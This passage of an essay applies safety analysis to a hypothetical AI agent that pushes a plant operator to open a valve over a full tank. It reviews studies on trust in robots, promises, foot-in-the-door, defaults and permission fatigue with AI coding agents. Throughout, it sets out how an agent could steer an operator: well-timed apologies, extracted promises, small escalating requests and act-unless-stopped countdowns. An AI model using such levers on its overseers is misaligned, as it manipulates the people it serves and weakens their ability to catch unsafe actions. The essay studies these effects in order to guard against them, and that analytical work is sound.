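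The researchers tested another 16 people with worse robot failures. Some had earlier seen the robot stop, and an experimenter had told them it had broken down. For others, the robot pointed to a dark room during the emergency. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of all 42 participants followed the robot, two waited with it, and three left by the marked exit. Since all of the first 26 followed the robot, 11 of these 16 did.

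Wagner, one of the researchers, reports in the slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that participants said they trusted the robot. They had focused on it, and few had noticed the exit sign. They rated the emergency low for realism, but their confusion scores changed noticeably. Some said they followed the robot because of its label, according to Engadget's *humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016).

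Wagner's own explanation is a false belief. He told the Georgia Tech Research Institute that people seem to think robots know more than they do and never make mistakes. That may be right, but the results also fit several other explanations:

- People who had not noticed the exit sign lacked a belief about the building, and may have had no particular opinion of the robot.
- People may have thought that a robot could be bad at finding conference rooms and still have good information about fires. That would not be a foolish thing to think about an emergency guide.
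- People who suspected that the emergency was staged were right, and could follow the robot without fear of harm.
- The robot may have become an "authority figure", as the researchers suggest. People sometimes obey authority without first judging its reliability.

In the main experiment, the robot pointed to an exit, so participants who thought it was showing them a way out were correct, even if it had not chosen the most sensible one. The dark-room condition is a better test because following the robot there was plainly a mistake, but it had only six participants.

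People's reports of their trust don't settle whether it is a belief or a feeling, because people give them after they have acted. In an earlier online study, *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015) asked people to find their way through a simulated maze, with or without a robot guide. People who chose to use the robot were much more likely to say they had trusted it (a correlation of 0.745, where 1 is a perfect match). Trust may have caused the choice, or people may have inferred from their choice that they had trusted the robot. The researchers also let participants answer that trust had played no part in their decision, an option they added after finding that some people who denied trusting the robot meant that they had actively distrusted it.

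About half of the people in the maze study reported less trust after the robot had performed badly. If trust is only an estimate of reliability, a bad performance should have had some effect in the smoky hallway too. Perhaps it did lower people's estimates, but not by enough to make them turn back. Wagner suggests that virtual tests may fail to capture how visceral these situations are. If so, fear and haste could have influenced people in the hallway as well as trust.

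### A bomb and an apology

Wagner's slides also describe two results that come closer to separating belief from trust. In an experiment by Booth and colleagues, a robot tried to get students who had recently received security warnings to let it through a secure door. When the robot had an excuse, 80% opened the door. In interviews afterwards, 15 people said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of those had let it in anyway.

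These 13 had thought of the danger, so a message saying that the robot might have a bomb would have added little. But people can consider a possibility without believing it. These 13 may have put the chance at one in a million, and they would surely have kept the door shut if they had known there was a bomb.

The other result comes from a simulated evacuation, in which a robot that had taken a roundabout route tried to win back people's trust with apologies and promises, such as "I promise to be a better guide next time." Wagner's measure of trust was about 23% when such messages came straight after the mistake, and about 70% when they came just before people chose an exit. A later apology is no better as evidence of reliability, so what people learned from the words can't easily explain the difference. Wagner hypothesises that the memory or feeling of an experience is short-lived. People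 may have forgotten an early apology by the time they needed it, or a late one may have reached them when they most wanted somebody to follow. An agent that apologises for last night's wrong reading just before asking for valve 3 could benefit from either effect.

### How trust changes the next reading

An example with invented numbers shows why the two kinds of trust need different treatment. Suppose the operator starts out thinking that tank B is as likely to be full as empty. The agent reports that it is empty, and the gauge then reads full. The agent is right 90% of the time, the gauge is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. The odds that the tank is full are

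(0.10/0.90) × (0.95/0.05)^*w*

where *w* is the weight that the operator gives to the gauge. With full weight, *w* = 1, the odds are 19 to 9, which is a probability of 68%.

| Operator | Agent's accuracy, in the operator's opinion | Weight on the gauge | Chance that the tank is full | The same, after learning that the agent is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 90% | 1 | 68% | 68% |
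| Overestimates the agent | 99% | 1 | 16% | 68% |
| Attached to the agent | 90% | 0.25 | 19% | 19% |

The second and third operators both wrongly conclude that the tank is probably empty, so belief-based classification correctly puts the agent's report in the same class for both. The earlier weeks of friendly messages are harder to classify. They gave the second operator an exaggerated belief about another controller, which also has a class. The third operator formed no mistaken belief about the agent from them, but they changed how that operator would treat a later reading from a gauge that the messages may never have mentioned.

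A defender of the scheme could say that the third operator has a false belief about the gauge. Giving it a quarter of its proper weight is the same as thinking it is right only 68% of the time. An analyst can check this by asking the operator how accurate the gauge is, or by watching how the operator responds when the gauge agrees with the agent. If the operator gives the gauge full weight when it agrees and discounts it only when it disagrees, no single figure for its accuracy will explain the pattern.

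STPA's extensions for human controllers already address this problem. Thornberry includes a category for flawed detection and interpretation of feedback, and France asks how the operator came to hold a belief. A scheme that sorts messages only by the resulting flaw leaves out how the operator arrived at it.

Attachment also complicates the correction test, because the third operator may discount the news that tank B is full, just as they discount other evidence against the agent. The analyst would have to check that the operator had accepted the correction, as in the proposed petition experiment.

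Reliability figures should help the second operator, especially if there are separate figures for levels and drain times. They won't help the third, who already knows them. Limits on warmth and attachment are more promising for that operator. The plant could restrict the agent that schedules transfers to talking about work, since the topic of conversation seems to affect the emotional kind of trust, or it could bar an agent that provides companionship from making requests about valves. It could also have someone who has never chatted with the agent read the gauge. However, operators may ignore a colder agent even when it is right.

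The plant, not the agent, should supply the reliability figures. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that people in a simulated emergency were more likely to follow a robot against the movement of a crowd when it explained itself. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that citations can increase trust in an AI model's answer even when they support it only weakly. An agent that presents its own accuracy figures might therefore gain more trust than the figures justify.

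## Why do people keep promises that a message has drawn from them?

The fourth of the seven valve messages reminds the operator of a promise to finish the transfer tonight. Suppose the agent asked for that promise at the start of the shift, mentioning that the supervisor was counting on the transfer, and the operator quickly agreed. By midnight tank B is full. The reminder is accurate, and the operator has not forgotten the promise.

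If the operator then opens valve 3, they may be acting on a belief about what the supervisor expects, which the process model can include. Or they may just want to keep their word, whatever the supervisor expects. Economists have spent nearly twenty years trying to tell these explanations apart, mostly with games played for small sums of money.

### Guilt or a given word

Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg proposed the expectation-based explanation in 2006. On their account, someone who makes a promise comes to think that the other person is counting on it, and keeps it to avoid feeling guilty about letting that person down. The promisor would feel just as bound if the same expectation had come from something other than a promise. On the rival, commitment-based explanation, people prefer to keep their word even if nobody expects them to.

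Most of the experiments use versions of one game. A "decider" chooses between two options called Roll and Don't Roll. Don't Roll gives the decider €14 and the recipient nothing. Roll gives the decider €10, and a die then gives the recipient €12 with a probability of 5/6, which is €10 on average. Ismayilov and Potters (2017), in *Elicited vs. voluntary promises*, write out the guilt explanation for this game. In slightly simplified form, the two options are worth

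u(Roll) = 10

u(Don't Roll) = 14 − *c* × *s* × 10

to the decider. Here *s* is a second-order belief, meaning a belief about a belief: it is the probability of Roll that the decider thinks the recipient has in mind. Multiplying it by 10 gives the amount that the decider thinks the recipient expects to receive. The constant *c* is the decider's sensitivity to guilt. The decider rolls if the guilt, *c* × *s* × 10, is greater than the €4 that rolling costs.

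Under the commitment-based explanation, the second line becomes 14 − *k*, where *k* is the decider's cost of breaking their own promise to this recipient. If the decider made no such promise, *k* is zero. Suppose *c* is 0.6, and *k* is 5 for a decider who did make one.

| Situation | *s* | Value of Don't Roll under guilt | Value of Don't Roll under commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decider promised to roll, and the recipient believes it | 0.8 | 9.2, so the decider rolls | 9, so the decider rolls |
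| Somebody else made the recipient that promise | 0.8 | 9.2, so the decider rolls | 14, so the decider doesn't |
| The decider promised, and the recipient doubts it | 0.3 | 12.2, so the decider doesn't | 9, so the decider rolls |

Charness and Dufwenberg's evidence came only from situations like the one in the first row. In their experiment, messages raised second-order beliefs and cooperation, and people with higher second-order beliefs cooperated more, as both explanations predict. The beliefs might not have caused the cooperation, since people who already intend to roll may assume that others expect them to.

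### A new partner after the promise

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, created the situation in the second row in a laboratory. In Jena, 192 students played eight rounds, never meeting the same person twice. In each round, two students exchanged short messages without knowing which of them would be the decider, and 79% of them promised to roll. The computer then picked the deciders and gave half of them a new recipient from another pair. It told only the deciders about the switch. Deciders with a new recipient could read that person's earlier chat, and nearly all did.

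A recipient who had received a promise therefore had the same expectations whether or not the computer had switched partners, and the decider knew this. If people keep promises to avoid guilt about disappointing expectations, deciders should roll as often for a recipient who had been promised by someone else as for one they had promised themselves. If people keep promises because they feel committed to them, deciders should roll more often for the person they had promised.

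Vanberg measured beliefs by having recipients guess what the decider would do, on a five-point scale from certainly Roll to certainly Don't Roll. Deciders then guessed the recipient's guess and earned 50 cents if they were right. Deciders who had made a promise and kept the same partner rolled 73% of the time. Those who had made a promise but were switched to a partner who had received a promise from someone else rolled 54% of the time, although the two groups had almost the same second-order beliefs about what the recipient expected (0.80 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1).

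The difference in beliefs was not statistically significant, but with only six independent sessions that is weak evidence of no difference. The deciders whose new partner had received no promise provide a better reason to think that beliefs cannot explain the result. Their second-order beliefs were much lower, at 0.62, yet they rolled 52% of the time. A difference of 0.14 in beliefs therefore went with a difference of only 2 percentage points in behaviour, so it is hard to see how a difference of 0.04 could account for 19 percentage points.

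Vanberg concluded that people prefer to keep promises for their own sake. This does not rule out guilt, since people may feel guilty about breaking a promise just because it is a promise. The disagreement is about what causes the guilt.

### Promises and informal agreements

Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2020), in *Promises and Partner-Switch*, think this experiment tested informal agreements rather than promises. The students in Jena chatted in pairs, and either one might turn out to be the decider. It was therefore natural to say "I'll roll if you will", and if both students said it, they had an informal agreement. A preference for honouring agreements might not extend to a promise that only one side made.

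They therefore repeated the partner switch in Rome with 226 students and a one-sided game. The recipient first chose whether to trust the decider or take a safe payment, and only the decider could send a message. The table compares the deciders in the two experiments who had made a promise.

| The decider's recipient | Jena: belief | Jena: rolled | Rome: belief | Rome: rolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
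| The person they had promised | 0.80 | 73% | 0.70 | 74% |
| Someone with a stranger's promise | 0.76 | 54% | 0.67 | 70% |
| Someone with no promise | 0.62 | 52% | 0.54 | 59% |

In an experiment in Rome, deciders treated a stranger's promise much like their own, and cooperated less when the recipient had received no promise. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues think this supports the expectation-based explanation in one-sided cases, and is compatible with a preference for honouring agreements.

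The two experiments may disagree less than they appear to in the table. If we treat every decision as independent, the 95% interval for the advantage of one's own promise over a stranger's runs from about 11 to 27 percentage points in Jena and from about −7 to 15 in Rome. The true intervals are probably wider, because the same people made several decisions. A moderate commitment effect of 12 or 13 points would fit both results.

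The valve promise partly resembles both designs. An operator who answers a request with "Yes, I'll finish it tonight" has made a one-sided promise. If the agent offered to handle the paperwork in return, the exchange looks more like an agreement, and the evidence from Jena suggests it could bind the operator regardless of expectations.

### Expectations that the promisor created

The result from Jena could also mean that people care about others' expectations only when they created those expectations themselves. Deciders who faced a promise made by someone else would then feel little guilt. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, call this conditional guilt aversion. They designed an experiment that changes what the recipient expects while keeping the recipient paired with the person who made the promise.

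In the game, a decider sent a message and the recipient decided whether to stay in. Both then learned whether the decider had been assigned a reliable random device, which gave a 5/6 chance of being able to pay, or an unreliable one, which gave a 1/6 chance. Only the decider learned whether payment was possible. A recipient who fully trusted a promise of $12 would expect $10 on average with the reliable device and $2 with the unreliable one. Deciders chose how much to pay in each case, assuming they could pay.

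After a promise, deciders gave an average of $7.08 with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one. The promise was the same in both cases, so commitment alone can't explain the difference. Among deciders who had made no promise, the amounts did not differ significantly between the devices. Ederer and Stremitzer did not assign promises at random, so they acknowledge that this finding could reflect the kind of person who makes promises.

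The recipient's expectations have a real but small effect. A fivefold change in what a trusting recipient could expect moved payments by 60 cents, while people who made promises gave about $2.16 more than people who did not. Some of that $2.16 must come from differences between the two groups, so it is not a measure of commitment either. The two explanations are compatible, as Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Promises, Expectations & Causation*. The same person may dislike both breaking their word and disappointing someone who relied on it.

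### Promises that nobody read, and promises on request

If people want to be consistent with their own words, they should keep a promise even if it is never delivered. Ismayilov and Potters (2012), in *Promises as Commitments*, had deciders write messages by hand, then delivered only half of them and told the writers which ones. Among writers whose messages were not delivered, 39% of those who had promised to roll did so, compared with 11% of those who had not promised. The two groups had the same second-order beliefs on average, so the difference looked like good evidence for commitment.

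Ismayilov and Potters changed their minds after a control experiment in *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* (2015). A further group, who could send messages but not make promises, cooperated just as much on average. The researchers concluded that promises had not made people trustworthy, and that cooperative people were simply more likely to make them. *Why do people keep their promises?* (Schwartz, Spires and Young, 2018) also found that only delivered promises affected behaviour. A promise that arrived after the recipient had decided whether to trust still had a smaller effect.

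These results count against the idea that saying "I'll do it" binds people through consistency alone. They don't rule out that people feel committed to a particular person who heard them say it.

The valve promise also differs from most of these because the agent asked for it. In Ismayilov and Potters's experiment on requested promises, recipients could write to the decider first. Of 84 recipients, 61 asked for a promise or asked the decider to roll, and 58 of them got a promise. Of the 23 deciders who received no such request, 14 promised.

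Half of the deciders who promised on request kept their word, about the same as those who had volunteered a promise. Overall, 49% of deciders rolled when the recipient had asked for a promise, compared with 50% in a separate group where recipients could not write at all. Yet the requests raised deciders' second-order beliefs from 53% to 66%, so more of them should have rolled if the expectation-based explanation were right. Ismayilov and Potters suggest that people may feel slightly less guilt about a promise they did not volunteer, which would cancel out the effect of the higher expectations.

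When recipients could write but did not ask, only 30% of deciders rolled. This could mean that a request helps, or that silence came across as distrust. The difference was not statistically significant, and recipients chose whether to ask. An agent can probably extract a promise from almost any operator, but the promise is much less certain to change what the operator does.

### What a promise creates

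Philosophers disagree along similar lines about why people ought to keep promises, as opposed to why they do. T. M. Scanlon bases the duty on expectations. He argues that someone who deliberately leads another person to expect something, knowing that the person wants to be sure of it, has a duty not to disappoint them. If you lend money to a friend who never repays his debts, and you don't believe his promise to repay you, the promise has not given you any expectation. Scanlon accepts that this promise does not create the usual duty.

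Joseph Raz and David Owens think this leaves out the main thing a promise does. For Raz, promising is a power to bind oneself by communicating the intention to do so, much as an owner can transfer property by signing it over. Owens argues that promises serve an interest in having authority over what other people do, which is different from an interest in knowing what they will do. On either view, the unreliable friend owes you the money because he gave you the right to demand it, even if you doubt he will pay.

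*Promises, Expectations, and Social Cooperation* (Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer, 2019) comes closest to testing the disbelieved promise, the third row of the first table. The researchers asked people online to imagine that they had either promised a seller to buy a product for $100 or said only that they planned to buy it but could not promise, and had then found it elsewhere for $85. They also varied how likely the seller thought the purchase was. The table gives people's average estimate of the chance that they would buy from the first seller.

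| The seller's expectation | No promise | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Certain they won't buy | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 50% chance | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Certain they will buy | 0.30 | 0.67 |

A promise mattered even when the seller was sure the buyer would break it, which neither Scanlon's view nor the guilt formula predicts. Expectations also mattered without a promise, and somewhat more with one. Mischkowski and colleagues conclude that all three effects exist.

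Nobody in this study bought anything, and people may overestimate how honourably they would act with $15 at stake. The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of promising, because people in the other group had expressly refused to promise and so had unusually good reason to feel free of any obligation. Still, an effect of 27 percentage points at zero expectation is the most direct evidence that a promise can motivate people even when nobody is counting on it.

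### Small requests that lead to larger ones

An agent might get the operator to open valve 3 without a promise, by first asking them to confirm the transfer schedule, then to line up the pipework, and finally to open the valve. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique, after experiments that Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published in 1966.

In the first experiment, researchers asked women in California to let a team of men spend two hours going through their cupboards and listing their household products. About 22% agreed when this was the first request, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap by telephone three days earlier. In the second experiment, researchers asked people to put a big, ugly careful-driving sign on their front lawn. About 17% agreed when there had been no earlier request, compared with 76% of those who had been willing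 to display a small sign about safe driving two weeks before.

Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agree to the small request may come to see themselves as the sort of person who helps. The best evidence is that even a small request on a different subject, such as signing a petition to keep California beautiful, raised agreement with the second request to about 47%. A different person made the second request, so people were not keeping a promise or trying to please someone they had already met.

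However, Freedman and Fraser did not measure what people believed about themselves. People could instead have learned that requests from strangers are harmless, or become more interested in civic causes. In a 1999 review of the later research, Jerry Burger concluded that several processes are involved, and that some make people less likely to agree to the second request.

Even if the self-image explanation is right, belief-based classification does not handle it well. None of the scheme's four subjects is the operator. An analyst could add the operator as a fifth, but would still have to say what is wrong with the belief. That would be difficult, because an operator who has helped the agent twice tonight and concludes "I'm a helpful colleague" is probably correct.

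### A promise to a machine

In all of these games, people made promises to other people, who stood to gain or lose money, so it is hard to say how strongly a promise to an AI agent would bind anyone. The petition study offers a hint, since leading people towards a pledge was among the AI's more effective strategies, but it did not separate the effect of the pledge from that of the rest of the conversation. The woman in Chen and Hiniker's interviews who kept swearing to her companion that she loved it may have felt that she owed it an answer. Neither case shows that people keep a promise because they made it to a machine.

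The explanations make different predictions. If guilt depends on disappointing someone, a promise to a scheduling program should have little force for an operator who thinks the program can't be disappointed. If promising gives someone a right, the operator should feel bound only if they think the program can hold one. An operator who feels bound by a promise to a program may therefore be mistaken about what they owe and to whom, and no gauge could correct that mistake.

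The agent can avoid the problem by passing the promise on to a person. If it says "I've told your supervisor you'll finish tonight", the user knows that a person has heard the promise. Schwartz and colleagues' results suggest that this would make a difference. To test it, an experiment could have people promise an AI agent that they will make a payment to another person, then tell half of them that the agent has passed the promise on. If only that half made the payment more often than people who had promised nothing, the agent would matter because it relayed the promise, not because people felt they owed it anything.

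### The operator who knows the level

Under the correction test, telling an operator that tank B is full will not stop them if they already knew it and are opening valve 3 to keep their promise.

This holds whether people keep promises to meet others' expectations or to honour a commitment. On the expectation-based explanation, the operator's belief that the supervisor is counting on the transfer is true if the supervisor really is, so this explanation supports belief-based classification less than it seems to. On the commitment-based explanation, the operator needs only to believe that they made a promise, which is also true. The debate among economists therefore matters less to an analyst than it first appears, because neither side claims that people keep promises because they hold a false belief.

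The scheme does cover an agent that exaggerates. If the supervisor would be happy to wait until morning, the operator has a false belief about another controller, which a phone call would correct. An analyst who applies the test only to levels and valves will miss this, because the false belief is about a person's expectations rather than the tank.

True information can also make a promise harder to break. Sengupta and Vanberg (2022), in *Promise keeping and reliance damage*, studied a game in which one player gave up a safe payment of either €3 or €7 to rely on another's promise. A coin toss set the amount afterwards, so it was no sign of how much the first player had trusted the second. The evidence suggested that people were more inclined to keep a promise when breaking it would make the other person regret having relied on it. An agent might therefore truthfully add that the supervisor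 turned down a relief crew because of the operator's promise. This would make the operator's beliefs about the situation more accurate and also increase the pressure to open the valve.

The games don't show how far that pressure would go, because keeping a promise in them cost only a few euros and helped the recipient. Opening valve 3 over a full tank could injure somebody, and most operators would say that a promise to finish a transfer never included that. A promise is more likely to tip a close decision. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the expected harm was 5 from waiting and 20 from opening the valve. If tank B is only nearly full and the chance of an injury is 15%, the expected harm from opening falls to 0.15 × 40 = 6. The operator should still wait, but a promise that counts for 2 would be enough to change the decision, even if all the operator's beliefs about the tank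 were correct.

The plant could bar the agent from asking for promises about production, and could also make such promises easy to escape. A standing rule could cancel them when a tank is above a set level, and a supervisor could release the operator by telephone. A release should work whether people keep promises because others expect them to or because they feel obliged, since it removes both the expectation and the obligation.

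## Why do people stay with a default that an AI system sets?

The fifth of the seven valve messages is "The valve opens in five minutes unless you stop it." Suppose the operator is dealing with an alarm elsewhere in the plant and doesn't answer, so valve 3 opens over a full tank. The operator has failed by omission.

People stay with defaults in many kinds of decision. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) discusses three explanations. People may read a default as a recommendation from whoever set it (endorsement), feel that they already have it and would lose it by switching (endowment), or keep it because changing it takes effort (ease). Only endorsement is plainly a belief. Endowment concerns how people value the options, and ease concerns the effort of choosing.

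Endowment can change a decision by itself. In an example with invented numbers, finishing the transfer tonight is worth 5 and the expected harm from opening valve 3 is 8. The operator knows both figures but counts losses double.

- If the valve stays shut by default, opening it gains 5 and loses 8. That is worth 5 − 2 × 8 = −11, so the operator leaves it shut.
- If the valve opens by default, stopping it gains 8 in avoided harm and loses 5 in output. That is worth 8 − 2 × 5 = −2, so the operator lets it open.

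The operator makes the wrong choice in the second case without being wrong about either figure.

### Evidence on the three causes

The best-known evidence comes from the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein. In 2003 they asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be an organ donor. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate and 79% when there was no default. People could switch with a click, so effort can explain little of the difference. The experiment doesn't show whether the rest came from people taking the default as a recommendation (endorsement) or being reluctant to give up what it had already given them (endowment).

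McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein argued in 2006 that a default is implied advice, because it reveals what the people who set it favour and others take it as the recommended choice. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study by Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them. We would expect this if defaults work partly as advice. An operator might similarly think that the agent must have checked the level before scheduling valve 3 to open. If it didn't, the operator has a false belief about another controller.

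Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 comparisons between opt-in and opt-out choices, covering 73,675 people. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. The results varied widely. Forty-six comparisons found a significant effect in the expected direction, ten found no significant effect, and two found that making an option the default made people less likely to choose it.

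To explain the variation, two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each of the three causes. Effects were 0.32 standard deviations larger for each extra point of endorsement, on a scale from 0 to 2, and 0.31 larger when the coders marked endowment as present rather than absent. Ease made no detectable difference (−0.05 per point).

This seems to favour belief and valuation over effort as explanations, but the evidence is weak. With a standard error of 0.15, the 95% interval for ease runs from about −0.34 to 0.24 per point, which overlaps the interval for endorsement. The coders were also guessing at what went on in participants' minds, and few of the studies made it much harder to leave the default. Governments sometimes do make it much harder, as when Chile replaced a tick box for opting out of organ donation with a notarised statement.

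Other researchers divide the causes differently. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* lists defaults among interventions that work through effort and reports an average effect of 0.58 from 14 observations, but an average can't show whether effort is the right category. Goldin and Reck (2017), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, warn that models of default effects are hard to tell apart empirically, even though they have different implications for whether a person's choice reveals what is good for them.

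### How much do defaults change?

Defaults are a kind of nudge, an intervention that changes how a choice is presented without forbidding anything or changing the incentives much. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined 447 effects of nudges and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, replied that journals had published too many of the successes. Their correction reduced the average to 0.04. For nudges that alter the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the average fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with an interval from 0 to 0.43. They considered this evidence inconclusive.

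Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also found average effects close to zero, but named defaults as an exception. They based this exception on the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, whose own checks suggested that the literature was, if anything, missing large effects. Those checks are less reliable when results vary as much as these do.

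Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objected to averaging such different nudges at all. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging? 43* (2026) adds that the corrected averages depend on the assumption that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. Because about 91% of the published effects are positive, an average near zero would then imply a large number of unpublished negative effects. The same data would appear if most nudges did almost nothing and a few did a lot. This second possibility is more useful to an analyst, who has to judge whether one particular default is dangerous.

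A default can change how many people are registered as organ donors much more than it changes how many donate. Countries that presume consent have far more registered donors, and *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019) concludes from a review that presumed consent can raise donation, though it is one of many factors. But Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, found no increase in donation after death in five countries that switched to presumed consent. Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared six countries that switched with 18 that did not, and estimated a 7% rise that was not statistically significant.

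The weak results don't show that a default on a valve would be weak, because relatives in all six countries could at first overrule the presumption of consent. By default, valve 3 opens without anyone having to confirm it.

Güntürkün and colleagues also found that donation by living people fell by 29%. Their surveys and experiments suggest this happened because people under an opt-out system were more inclined to think there were already enough organs. A default can therefore create beliefs about matters other than the choice itself. For example, an operator might assume that a plant where valves can open on a timer must have a cut-out to prevent overflow. If it has none, the operator has a false belief about how the process behaves, even though no message mentioned a cut-out.

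### When an agent asks first

Like the valve agent, an AI coding agent can be designed to ask before acting or to act unless stopped. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they review plans more carefully than these requests, or that plans more often need changing.

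Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than most users, and those who saw 50 requests may have differed from the rest. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

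In another experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved between 40% and 67% of requests for actions that went beyond the task, depending on the permission system. People do refuse some bad requests, but only 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) believed that they read permission requests carefully.

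Someone who approves a request to run a command is technically departing from the default, because the command would not run if they did nothing. But repetition has made approval so automatic that the default now offers little protection.

Many users change the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. The wish to save effort can evidently lead people to change a default as well as keep it, since changing one setting saves hundreds of approval clicks.

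Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many dangerous actions people stop. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

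In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automatic check the default for new sessions on several plans. Actions now go ahead unless the check blocks them. The valve message works the same way, except that the only check is an operator who may be busy.

### What the countdown changes

Compare the countdown with a request for approval, "May I open valve 3?", while tank B is full.

| The operator | After the request | After the countdown message |
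|---|---|---|
| Knows the tank is full and responds | Refuses, and the valve stays shut | Stops it, and the valve stays shut |
| Knows the tank is full but is busy with an alarm | Doesn't answer, and the valve stays shut | Doesn't answer, and the valve opens |
| Thinks the tank is empty | Approves, and the valve opens | Lets it open |

In the middle row, the operator knows the same facts about the tank and does nothing in both cases. The cases differ only in what happens when the operator does nothing.

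Let *r* be the chance that the operator considers the message in time, and *m* the chance that an operator who considers it lets the valve open. The chance of an unsafe opening is

*rm* after a request, and *rm* + (1 − *r*) after the countdown message.

If *r* is 0.8 and *m* is 0.1, the chance of an overflow is 8% with the request and 28% with the countdown. If better information then brings *m* down to zero, the request becomes safe, but the countdown still leaves a 20% chance of an overflow. Asking is not a complete remedy, though. If *m* were about 0.86, as it was for Anthropic's testers, the chances would be 69% and 89%, and the plant would need an interlock that keeps valve 3 shut while tank B is full.

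Time pressure may also strengthen the default. White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) found in *The Limits of Defaults* that defaults favouring an action had a greater advantage when people had little time to decide, and little or no advantage when they had longer. An operator can easily read one line in five minutes, unless the alarm takes up all of that time. People also tend to judge harm that they allow less harshly than harm that they cause, which psychologists call omission bias. An operator who would never open valve 3 over a full tank may feel less responsible for failing to stop it from opening.

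The danger comes from the timer, not the wording of the notice. The notice makes the plant safer, because without it the operator would have had no chance to intervene. In STPA, the agent's scheduled command to open the valve is itself an unsafe control action, and the operator's failure to stop it is a second one. An analyst who classifies only the notice will find that it produces a true belief and may miss the scheduled command.

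### When missing attention is a missing belief

A defender of belief-based classification could reply that the busy operator lacked a belief about valve 3, because they were not thinking about it when it opened. Whether that is right depends on how the operator would have answered if asked, just before then, what the valve was about to do.

| The operator's answer | Flaw in the process model | A useful remedy |
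|---|---|---|
| "I didn't know it was going to open." | Missing belief | An alert that the operator must acknowledge |
| "I've still got two minutes to stop it." | False belief about the time left | A visible countdown |
| "It's about to open! I'd forgotten." | None, since the operator can recall the facts | A reminder at the right moment |
| "It's about to open, but I can't leave this alarm." | None | A valve that stays shut unless someone opens it |

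Missing attention should count as a missing belief when it kept the person from learning something, as in the first row. The operator in the third row had already learned it. Calling that lapse a missing belief too would put the two operators in the same class, even though the first needs to receive the message and the third needs to remember it.

The correction test can obscure this difference because announcing "Tank B is full" both informs and interrupts the operator. A fairer test would compare that announcement with the instruction "Check valve 3" alone. If the two worked equally well, the operator probably needed the interruption more than the fact.

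Reports of real incidents show a similar division. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 31, the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files, so the user lacked a belief that a better request could have supplied. In 80, the action was approved automatically, often because the user had turned off the requests to avoid answering hundreds of them. Clearer wording could not have helped then, since there was no request to read. It might have helped earlier, because the study concludes that too many uninformative requests drive people to allow everything.

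## Is a person who simply follows an AI system's instructions a controller or an actuator?

The sixth of the seven valve messages is "Open valve 3 now." Suppose the operator opens the valve at once, without looking at the gauge, and tank B overflows. The operator may have had no belief, true or false, about the level at that moment.

An analyst can model this operator as a controller or as an actuator. In *STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024), a controller decides which control action to give and when, while an actuator receives a control action and executes it. If the operator is a controller, opening valve 3 over a full tank is the operator's own unsafe control action, and the agent's order is one of its causes. If the operator is an actuator, the only unsafe control action is the agent's. An actuator can also execute an action badly, but this operator executed it perfectly.

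| | Operator as controller | Operator as actuator |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | The agent's order and the operator's decision to obey it | The agent's order |
| Questions for the analyst | What did the operator believe, and how did they decide? | Did the order arrive, and did the operator carry it out promptly and correctly? |
| Typical repairs | A second gauge, training, a right to refuse | An interlock, better checks inside the agent, confirmation of orders |
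| What the analyst may miss | The operator never uses the second gauge | The operator refuses a sound order, or could have stopped a bad one |

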